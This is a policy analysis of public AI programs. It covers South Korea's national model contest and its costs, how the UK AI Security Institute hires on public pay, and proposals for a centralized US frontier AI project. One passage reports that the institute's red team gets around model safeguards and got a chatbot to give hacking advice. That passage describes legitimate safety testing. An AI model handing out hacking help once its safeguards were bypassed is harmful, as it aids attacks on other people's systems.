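The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes the objection Motif filed. The company asked for detailed scores and whether the users had known whose model they were testing, but it didn't ask to be reinstated. ZDNet Korea reported in September that the ministry had rejected the objection and would explain its reasons later. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis also checked suspicions that teams were tuning their models to the index, and it found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting.

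A government that wants offices and factories to use a model has good reason to reward usability. In 서's survey of experts, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that giving a foreign index too much weight would steer the national budget toward a foreign leaderboard. But he also wanted the ministry to measure usability with reproducible figures, such as response times and running costs, instead of impressions. In *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, 안 (2026) thinks any team's loss would have caused an outcry, because the government had never decided what kind of project this was.

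### More than eleven months behind

The first models from the three surviving teams took between 1.4 × 10²⁴ and 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, estimated with the usual formula from the companies' own figures. That is about half as many as DeepSeek's V3 took a year earlier. The index scores in the table are for the teams' second models.

| Team | First model | Parameters (active) | Second model | Index score |
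|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage | Solar Open | 102 billion (12 billion) | Solar Open2 | 37 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | 519 billion (33 billion) | A.X K2 | 35 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 236 billion (23 billion) | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 |
| Motif (eliminated) | none in the first review | | Motif 3 | 47 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro offers a way to estimate the capability lag, because it scored 44 on this index and CAISI rated it about level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주* (서, 2026) reports that the three surviving teams had submitted their second models by mid-July 2026, eleven months after GPT-5. All three models scored well below V4-Pro, so they were more than eleven months behind the frontier, and LG's was probably much further behind. Motif 3 scored a little above V4-Pro, so its lag was probably just under a year. These estimates could shift by some months because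 the index and CAISI use different tests.

None of the survivors was close to the 95% target. Upstage's score was 73% of GLM-5.2's, SK Telecom's was 69% and LG's was 61%. Motif reached 92%, but GLM-5.2 was only the best open-weight model, and the target was measured against the world's leading models, open or closed.

### What each team cost the public

The ministry is lending each surviving team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026. According to 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (2026), an official put the rental value at 40 billion won per team, which is about $30 million, or $6.80 per chip-hour. A B200 can do roughly 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so this is equivalent to about $3 per H100-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed.

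By the end of the second review, the government had spent over 200 billion won on the project, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'* (2026). If the ministry had divided this money equally among the five teams in the first stage and the four in the second, each team would have received about 22 billion won per stage. Including the current chips, a surviving team would have received about 84 billion won ($62 million) by the end of January 2027. SK Telecom will have received less because it used its own chips at first.

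The $62 million is less than a third of what Zhipu spent on research computing in a year, but it is only part of the cost of a Korean model. The companies pay most of their researchers, paid for the models they built before the contest, and may be using more chips than the state lends them. Their own spending is not public.

At 30% utilization, 1,000 B200 chips can perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, slightly more than V4-Pro's pretraining required. But a team also needs chips for experiments and post-training. The final run usually gets a tenth to a quarter of the computing, which here would be between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The surviving teams' first models took about that much to train. To train a much larger model, a company would have to add a lot of its own money.

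### The state's money and the companies' teams

Most of the skill behind these models came from the companies. LG had presented EXAONE 4.0 before the ministry chose its teams, and Upstage had been releasing models since 2023. Motif had a small research staff and received state support for only one stage, but it beat the teams that had been in the contest from the start. So the amount of public money a team received doesn't explain how good its model was.

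The state changed what the companies built. SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, released in July 2025, was based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. By December the company had trained a model seven times as large from scratch. LG's models grew from 32 billion parameters to 236 billion over the same months. Both companies might have trained larger models anyway, but SK Telecom had little commercial reason to stop building on a free model.

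Giving up the reuse of foreign models left the Korean teams with less capable models. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and start with a score of 51, which none of the Korean teams reached after a year of work. Unlike Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Korean team also had to pay for all of its model's pretraining. In return, Korea got several teams that can train a large model themselves, which would matter if China restricted the release of its best models. The contest's money went largely toward this ability, so its capability per dollar was bound to look poor next to that of a program free to reuse foreign models.

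### Competition as a way to spend public money

The threat of elimination seems to have helped. The Korean teams had to deliver a finished model at every review, whereas Argonne could spend three years on AuroraGPT without losing its machine to a better team. The ministry could also stop funding one team without ending the whole project. Cutting funding is politically much harder when a state laboratory has only one team. But the ministry provided the chips in advance, so it bore part of the cost if a model disappointed, unlike a buyer with a fixed-price contract.

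Competition also meant that the state paid for the same work several times. If the teams received equal shares, about a third of the first 200 billion won went to teams that have since left the contest. The three remaining teams are now pretraining separately, with 1,000 chips each. Together, those 3,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in half a year, enough to train the hypothetical frontier model if they did nothing else.

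The frequent reviews also took up the teams' time. Before the second review, they were busy presenting research and service demonstrations to show that their models were useful. Elimination could also damage a company's reputation, and Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung acknowledged in Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) that the contest had stigmatized the losers. A well-known company may decide it has more to lose than to gain by entering, in which case the contest no longer compares the country's best developers.

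The target stayed at 95%, but each new frontier model made it harder to reach. The ministry raised the number of chips per team from about 768 in the first half of 2026 to 1,000 in the second, an increase of 30%, while OpenAI's total computing capacity had been doubling about every six months. The Korean teams would have had to improve their methods much faster than the leaders improved theirs to stay the same distance behind.

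### Ten thousand chips for the next attempt

The government has since concluded that the contest can't produce a frontier model. Ryu said in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"* (안, 2026) that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources. He thinks matching the American companies is unrealistic and is aiming for a model close to the best Chinese open ones.

The new frontier project will run alongside the contest, whose third review should finish in mid-February 2027. On 2 December 2026 parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won ($3.4 billion) for developing a top-tier model (김, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, 2026). The ministry's September proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data (서, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, 2026). The data would cost almost $600 per million tokens, so the ministry evidently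 wants material far more valuable than ordinary web text.

The chips would have about 18 times the computing power that each contest team has now. At 30% utilization, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, enough for most of 2026's Claude models, in a little over three months. A lack of computing power would then no longer rule out a strong model, but the methods for building one would still be missing.

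Concentrating so much money creates a political problem that the contest avoided. The ministry first planned to give the frontier project to the contest's two winners. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that giving more than 10,000 chips to particular companies could have looked like favoritism (서's *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"* (2026)). The ministry therefore opened the project to other applicants and decided to buy shares instead of giving grants, so the public can benefit from any profits. Companies must also bring in private money. An opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private, and worried that the government would pressure companies to contribute. That total, about $12 billion, is only slightly more than Anthropic's latest quarterly computing bill.

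The frontier model may also compete for users with the models that win the contest. In Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that if the frontier model succeeds, companies and public offices would choose it over the winners. The ministry says industry will still need cheaper, specialized models. It hopes to choose the companies for the frontier project as early as February, but in October it had not yet decided who would lead the project or whether to set up a new company for it.

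## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring frontier researchers on public pay

South Korea's ministry left recruitment to the companies. A government that wanted to train a frontier model with its own staff would have to hire people who can earn far more elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute offers the best evidence on whether it could, because the institute competes with the frontier labs for many of the same researchers and pays its staff from public money. It tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, but doesn't train frontier models itself.

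### A start-up next to the prime minister

The British government announced the institute's forerunner, a £100 million taskforce, in April 2023 (Computer Weekly). A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release. In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

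The institute had unusually close ties to the prime minister's office. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, had led the domestic affairs team in Sunak's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, later also advised the prime minister on AI. These ties probably helped when ordinary civil service rules got in the way.

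When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as the taskforce's chair in June 2023, he found only one frontier AI researcher in the responsible department, with three years of experience. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined experience, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put at 50 years after eleven weeks and 150 after eighteen. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). That averages about seven years each, although a few veterans could account for much of the total.

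Some of the recruits were well known. Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led governance work. Chris Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalls a candidate telling him in July 2023 that the taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving, who joined about six months later.

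### Exemptions from the pay and hiring rules

The institute's first job adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000 (The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*). To pay this much, it adds a large technical allowance to a much lower base salary. The current pay bands come from *Misuse Red Team*, an institute advert for researchers and engineers that closed in September 2026.

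| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 a year at the top level. The totals are the same as in Jobijoba's April 2025 advert, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*. Base salaries have since risen by 8% to 12%, but the institute cut the allowance by the same amounts in pounds. The bands are still high for British public research. In November 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a post in its fundamental research division.

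Hiring rules were a separate obstacle. British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts through fair and open competition, but a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can grant exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked for help in 2024. The institute's candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role without making a separate case for each hire. In return, the institute had to hold several technical and behavioral interviews per candidate and report on its use of the exceptions. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions and extended the scheme to other public bodies.

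Candidates expect hiring to take a week, but the Commission doesn't report how quickly the institute hires. The September advert lists six possible stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and requires a criminal record check before appointment. Few people can complete all of this in a week. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also mentions rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can keep experts who haven't lived in the UK for long out of classified work.

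The Incubator for AI, another unit in the same department, grew slowly. It builds tools for public services, and it went from 30 people in November 2023 to just over 40 by September 2024, about 60% of its target, according to *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024).

### Staff, budget and departures

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in total government backing. The full staff, including policy and operations, is probably larger. When the institute's strategy principal, Brigit Goebelbecker, took a new job, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* reported that the institute had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over the previous two years.

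If 100 technical employees all earned the maximum of £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the annual budget. The institute could therefore afford to pay its best researchers considerably more, but the ceiling, which keeps pay consistent with the rest of the public sector, prevents it.

The institute has not published a turnover rate, but several prominent people have left. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce announced as a research director in October 2023, had left by February 2024, and the academic David Krueger returned to his university after six months. Much of the leadership changed in 2026. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, replaced him (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Leung gave up her full-time posts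 at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Goebelbecker left for the foundation in October, when the institute was also inviting interest in a research director's post.

None of these people left for a frontier lab, so better pay may not have been the main reason they left. But most of them were leaders, and the young engineers labs most want to hire may behave differently.

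Staff also face political risk. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that housed the institute. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes twelve months, or three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly). The institute has still outlasted two changes of prime minister.

### How large the pay gap is

The institute pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000, about $195,000. The US General Schedule, which covers most federal employees below executive level, had almost the same maximum in 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares federal pay with the AI industry's. The last column of the table below divides each amount by the UK institute's maximum.

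| Employer | Annual pay | Ratio to $195,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | $87,000–$195,000 | 0.4–1.0 |
| US federal staff, General Schedule | up to $195,200 | 1.0 |
| US federal executives | up to $250,600 | 1.3 |
| US national laboratories | set by each laboratory's contractor | varies |
| AI companies, median software engineer | over $500,000 | over 2.6 |

The median engineer at an AI company thus earns more than two and a half times the institute's maximum salary, and about 3.4 times the salary at level 5, the middle of its scale. The gap is probably smaller for someone choosing between employers in London, because American companies tend to pay most in the United States.

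The gap is much larger for the most sought-after researchers. The think tank cites reports that Meta offered up to $1.5 billion to new members of its superintelligence team in 2025. Such packages normally pay out over several years, largely in shares. Spread over six years, $1.5 billion would be $250 million a year, almost 1,300 times the institute's maximum. The New York Times reports that by 2026 many of the institute's own staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Two million dollars a year would be about ten times what the institute can pay. Even DeepSeek reportedly offered some candidates almost seven times the institute's maximum.

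Part of the gap is equity, which public bodies can't offer. The median of $500,000 comes from Levels.fyi, a website that usually counts shares and bonuses as well as salary. The think tank doesn't separate them, but if half the package were shares, the cash part would be $250,000, or 1.3 times the institute's maximum. The shares can also become worth far more than the salary. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026. Shares worth $100,000 at the start could have been worth up to $22 million by the end, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

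Joining a government can mean giving up gains from shares. To avoid a conflict of interest, Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, and US rules make many recruits sell most of their shares in technology companies. But a researcher who has already made millions from shares can more easily afford a few years on a public salary.

### American ways around the ceiling

The institute's American counterpart is CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual funding. The $10 million would pay about 51 people at the top of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, with nothing left for computing.

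US agencies already have some freedom in how they hire for AI. Until 2028, they can skip most of the usual competitive procedure for technical AI posts, and they can borrow people from universities and nonprofits. They can also pay bonuses of 25% of salary, or 50% with permission, but salary and bonuses together normally can't exceed $250,600. The federal personnel office may allow higher pay for positions it considers critical. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to go further and let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range.

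The largest new scheme, the US Tech Force, avoids the pay problem by requiring only one or two years of service. The government announced it in December 2025 with places for 1,000 fellows and received over 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. This suggests that many technologists would consider a short spell in government, but not how many of them could train a frontier model. The program also spreads its fellows across agencies in teams of 30 to 40.

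The national laboratories have more freedom to set pay because their contractors, not the federal government, employ most of the staff. They still can't offer shares in a fast-growing company.

### What the institute offers instead of money

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its 2023 report, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI because she wanted a public body to make decisions about AI on people's behalf (TIME's *Jade Leung*). Irving gave similar reasons in an essay for the AI Security Institute, saying that most people at the labs mean well but face constant pressure to put speed before caution, and that governments can help coordinate safer behavior.

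This motive might not draw researchers to a state program that trains frontier models. Someone who joined the institute because they worried about a race between companies could think a government entrant would make the race worse. A state program would have to recruit people for another purpose, such as national independence or public control of the technology. Some researchers would surely join for those reasons, but the institute's success is weak evidence of how many.

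Access to unreleased models would be even harder to keep. In April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Such access gives researchers a rare chance to compare several companies' systems. But companies grant it because the institute tests their models, and they would have little reason to grant it to a competitor. Even in 2023, TIME reports, the labs refused when the government asked for their models' weights, and officials later conceded privately that asking had been a mistake.

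The institute's researchers also learn less about training than their access might suggest. The AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to companies' approaches to development, but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The institute may learn about safety measures without seeing training methods. A lab employee, by contrast, can use the company's unreleased models and learn how colleagues built them.

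Early responsibility would carry over better to a state program that trains models. Xander Davies, one of the two leaders of the institute's misuse red team, was 25 in May 2026. His team tries to get around the safeguards on new models, and it got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours. A new training program would also have senior jobs to fill, and DeepSeek has shown that inexperienced researchers can do excellent work when they can choose their own problems. But a team of several hundred has proportionally fewer of these jobs, and a long training run needs many people to do maintenance on someone else's schedule. The institute also advertises freedom from product pressure, which a program with a model to deliver couldn't offer to the same extent.

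The institute can offer researchers priority access to national machines worth over £1.5 billion, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. These are ample for testing models and experimenting with smaller ones. But Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the kind used to train Apertus, about half as many as Alps, the Swiss machine. At the speed the Swiss team reached, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly two years. Unless the government bought far more chips, a researcher who wants to work on the largest runs would still have to join a lab.

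### Whether a whole training team would come

Lockwood, who left a DOE laboratory for industry, argues in his notes on government and AI that government "will never catch up", partly because paying customers push companies harder than scientists push a public laboratory. He advises public employers to plan for constant turnover and to offer sabbaticals and joint appointments. He doesn't think they can rely on work-life balance, since highly motivated people work too much anywhere and many large technology companies offer it too. He also thinks unstable budgets drive people away.

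The institute is good evidence against the claim that top researchers won't work for a government. Irving could have stayed at Google DeepMind, and many of his colleagues at the institute had far better offers. Their work also suggests that the institute didn't have to settle for weaker candidates. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reports that they evaluated 16 models in that year. Other governments and some leading developers now use their testing software. They published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it, and security experts widely cited those findings.

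However, the institute has mostly hired people who test models and study their safety. Some have trained or fine-tuned language models, and the red team has published work on filtering pretraining data. None of this requires keeping tens of thousands of chips busy for months or building thousands of environments for reinforcement learning. A frontier program would most need the engineers who do that work, and fewer of them may be willing to take a large pay cut for the sake of public safety.

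Hiring enough people is also a problem. The institute took about three years to grow from one researcher to just over 100 technical staff. At that average pace, a team of 300 would take about nine years to build, and some people would leave during that time. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Short stays work well for testing because each evaluation is fairly short. If a 300-person training team stayed for two years on average, the government would have to hire 150 replacements a year, more than the institute's whole technical staff by some counts. The team would also lose knowledge of what had gone wrong in earlier training runs each time someone left.

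Even if 300 people accepted public pay, the saving would be small. At $195,000 each, they would cost $58.5 million a year, compared with $150 million at the industry median of $500,000. If the program also spent $1 billion a year on research computing, the $91.5 million saved on salaries would buy about 9% more. Under Greenblatt's formula for how labor and research computing combine, that would make up for the team being about 7% less productive. If the team were half as productive, the program would need 2.3 times as much computing to progress at the same speed, which would cost an extra $1.3 billion a year.

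The formula is only a rough guide, and money doesn't guarantee a better team. But a government ready to spend billions on chips would gain little by keeping a $195,000 pay ceiling. The political problem is harder, because matching the industry median would mean paying ordinary engineers about twice the maximum for a US federal executive.

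## The proposal for a single US government project

A government that can't hire a training team one by one could try to bring existing teams together. Several American authors have proposed or predicted this for the US frontier labs, usually citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as the model. Their reasons concern security more than cost. But such a project could spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it matters whether it would get as much capability per dollar as the separate companies do.

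### From a forecast to an official recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to a startup. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The arrangement would be closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies, and the researchers wouldn't have to become state employees.

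Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research on the chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner still prefers the government to private companies, which he thinks could not keep Chinese spies out and would have no right to command a decisive weapon.

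In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, according to a passage that readers discussed in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). It didn't ask the government to train the models itself.

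The consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. The resulting study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), concludes that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project. But most of the specialists asked, including some inside the government, didn't think the government could run it well from day to day, because AI moves too fast and needs quick, confident decisions about people and money. They would limit the government to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the models and the chain of command.

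Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could pay for everything. The large cloud companies were expected to invest $300 billion in infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is almost a fifth of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. Under their plan, private investors would keep funding the models, and so provide most of the money, in return for a share of the profits. The government would set the goals and pay for security, control and oversight.

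### How the government could force a merger

The government could centralize the labs' work without buying them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how it might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept contracts necessary for national defense. If the government took most of the available chips, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run.

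In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, the Department of War threatened to invoke the law and then designated the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* A government can use such a law to seize chips and model weights, but a lab's value also lies in what its researchers know and have never written down, and they can resign.

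Other authors want outright public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a dangerous technology in the hands of a few rich owners. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* considers what should happen if the two companies can't turn a profit, and points out that the best models are very similar and that Chinese competitors give comparable ones away. A state might buy a failing lab cheaply, but if models are that interchangeable, it could also save the money and rent whichever was best.

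### Public models, allies and advance purchases

Milder proposals would leave the private labs independent. One is for the government to build public models alongside theirs. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, supports this on national security grounds. The government would then depend less on a few suppliers. Its staff would also know from experience what training costs, so they could tell when a company was overcharging.

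Lockwood, in *The national security case for public AI*, criticizes the group's comparison of AI companies with public utilities. A utility serves customers in one place, whereas AI companies have competitors and suppliers worldwide. He also asks what could count as an "innovative start-up" in a business that needs data centers costing billions. These are better arguments against regulating the labs like power companies than against a public model. Cost is a bigger problem for a public model. A frontier model would need its own research program as large as a lab's. A model a year behind would need only about a sixth of the compute, but officials who wanted the best model would still have to buy a private one.

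Aschenbrenner would also bring in allies. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. Including allies would add researchers and money, but several governments would have to agree on who gets access and where the data centers go.

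A third model is Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It supported several companies at once and promised to buy their vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Pfizer would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if regulators authorized its vaccine. For AI, the government could promise a fixed sum for a model that passed secret tests by a certain date. South Korea's contest is similar, except that the ministry lends the teams chips in advance.

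The government could also remain a customer. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* notes that private companies still produce most electricity, steel and computers, even though armies depend on them. On this view, the state does not have to own a technology's production just because the technology is vital to defense. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) likewise argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

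### How large the project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much compute a national project could put into one training run by the end of 2027. The estimate starts from the share of US GDP spent on earlier projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, and NASA received 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo program. The same shares of 2025 GDP would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

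They then assumed that the government would spend the larger amount every year for three years, with 80% going to hardware. An H100 provided about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, and later chips would provide 30% more each year. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. With 40% utilization, and 8-bit arithmetic that doubles the speed, the calculation is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

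As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American customers at about $230 billion a year. A project that took over most of those chips would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimated that this would allow a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ operations, though 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic give only about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, which is 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025 and about 10,000 times GPT-4's. On the trend at the time, private companies would have reached this scale about two years later.

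The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption and almost eight times what Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September 2026. Berg and Ho think this is achievable because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The 7.4-gigawatt figure works out to 274 watts per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 and its share of the server drew 1,275 watts. Newer chips account for much of the difference, but Berg and Ho also list 40% utilization among their power assumptions. If they reduced the power in proportion to utilization, they were too optimistic, since a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. At full power, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts.

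### The project's budget and private spending in 2026

Private spending has made an Apollo-sized budget look less extraordinary. The cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, more than that budget. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If Anthropic kept spending at its third-quarter rate for a year, the two companies together would spend around $90 billion, over a third of the project's annual budget.

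The number of chips has also grown quickly. The five developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimated had 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If all five doubled their capacity every six months, as OpenAI had been doing, they would have about 24 million by the end of 2026. The others have probably grown more slowly, but the industry is heading toward 27 million without a national project. A project would therefore gain its size mainly by concentrating chips that companies would have bought anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that merging existing resources alone would multiply the computing power behind the largest project by four to five.

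Berg and Ho's calculation doesn't measure efficiency. It assumes the same chip prices and 40% utilization whoever manages the project, so it gives the same result for a badly run project as for a well-run one. It also assumes that a run this large would be useful. A model with 10 trillion active parameters would have to process about 2,000 trillion tokens to use 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is roughly 60 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on. The labs have lately advanced in other ways, and most Claude models of 2026 took less than a thousandth as many operations. Berg and Ho acknowledge that increasing the scale so quickly would be difficult, because developers normally need a series of smaller runs to find problems first.

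### What a merger could save

A formula from Ho and colleagues, which relates capability to compute, gives an estimate of the benefit of pooling chips. Multiplying the compute by 4.5 adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, to a model's capability. Better methods normally add 0.297 a year, so the additional chips are worth about ten months of progress. The project would get this advantage only once, and would lose it after about two and a half years if the merger slowed progress in methods by a third.

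The labs also use many of their chips to serve customers, about half in OpenAI's case. If the project took all the chips, it would cut off the users whose payments help fund the research. If it took only the chips used for research, it would have far fewer.

Sharing methods could save more. Researchers at the labs told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times as efficient and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. If five labs each have such secrets, a merged team could combine them with little effort. But ideas that are so easy to explain also spread easily when people change jobs. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have similar scores, perhaps because the companies already learn a lot from each other, in which case a merger would add little. They may instead be making the same discoveries independently, and a merger would then free many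 researchers from repeating each other's work.

Avoiding duplicate final training runs would save relatively little computing. If five equally large labs each use a tenth of their research computing on final runs, replacing those five runs with one saves 8% of the total. The duplicated earlier experiments probably use more computing. Some duplication is also useful in case one run's settings turn out to be poor. A second large run of Apertus with a different learning rate, for instance, might have produced a better model.

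Government backing could speed up construction. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts takes five to seven years to set up but could be ready in just over two without delays from permits and suppliers. They suggest using the Defense Production Act to exempt data centers and their power plants from environmental review, although a White House official warned them that such exemptions can be hard to defend in court. But the government could give private companies the same exemptions without merging the labs.

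### Clearances, compartments and secure buildings

The project would lose some of the people it was meant to bring together. Few researchers would accept ordinary public pay, but a project that used contractors could keep their salaries at market rates. Security clearances would be a bigger problem. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad, many of them in China. Harris and Harris consider the normal process for top secret clearance too slow and want a faster private one, along with a larger program for admitting foreigners.

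Those who passed would work under conditions most AI researchers have never experienced. Harris and Harris list detailed questions about relatives and travel, monitoring of communications, and inspections of personal phones and laptops. They accept that these measures slow research and frustrate researchers. Aschenbrenner expects constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

Greenblatt's formula for labor and research computing gives a rough estimate of how much losing researchers would slow progress. If a third of them left or failed the checks, progress would slow by about 20%, and the project would need 64% more research computing to compensate. If half left, progress would slow by about 32%. The formula doesn't account for differences in researchers' ability, so losing the best ones would slow progress more than it estimates.

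Secret projects also divide their work into compartments, so that a spy in one group learns little about the others. But this division also keeps researchers from noticing when another group has already solved their problem. The Manhattan Project separated its sites but let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work fairly freely with each other. An AI project could allow similar discussion within one research site. If it put each former lab in its own compartment, it would lose much of the benefit of sharing methods.

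Securing the data centers would cause further delay. A security expert told Harris and Harris that protecting models against most operations by the leading cyber powers would take at least 18 months to two years. To withstand those countries' top-priority operations, the project would almost certainly need new data centers, with electronic shielding and parts from trusted suppliers. That would be hard to arrange quickly. For example, one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that manage servers, and some other parts have only Chinese suppliers.

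This delay would probably hurt the project more than the extra construction cost would. If security made the hardware 20% more expensive, the project could buy about a sixth less computing with the same money. That loss is equivalent to little more than a month of progress in methods under the capability formula. But the compute needed for a given capability normally falls to about a fifteenth in 18 months, so a project that paused its research until a secure building was ready would return far behind. To avoid this, the project would have to keep working in ordinary data centers until then and accept the risk of theft.

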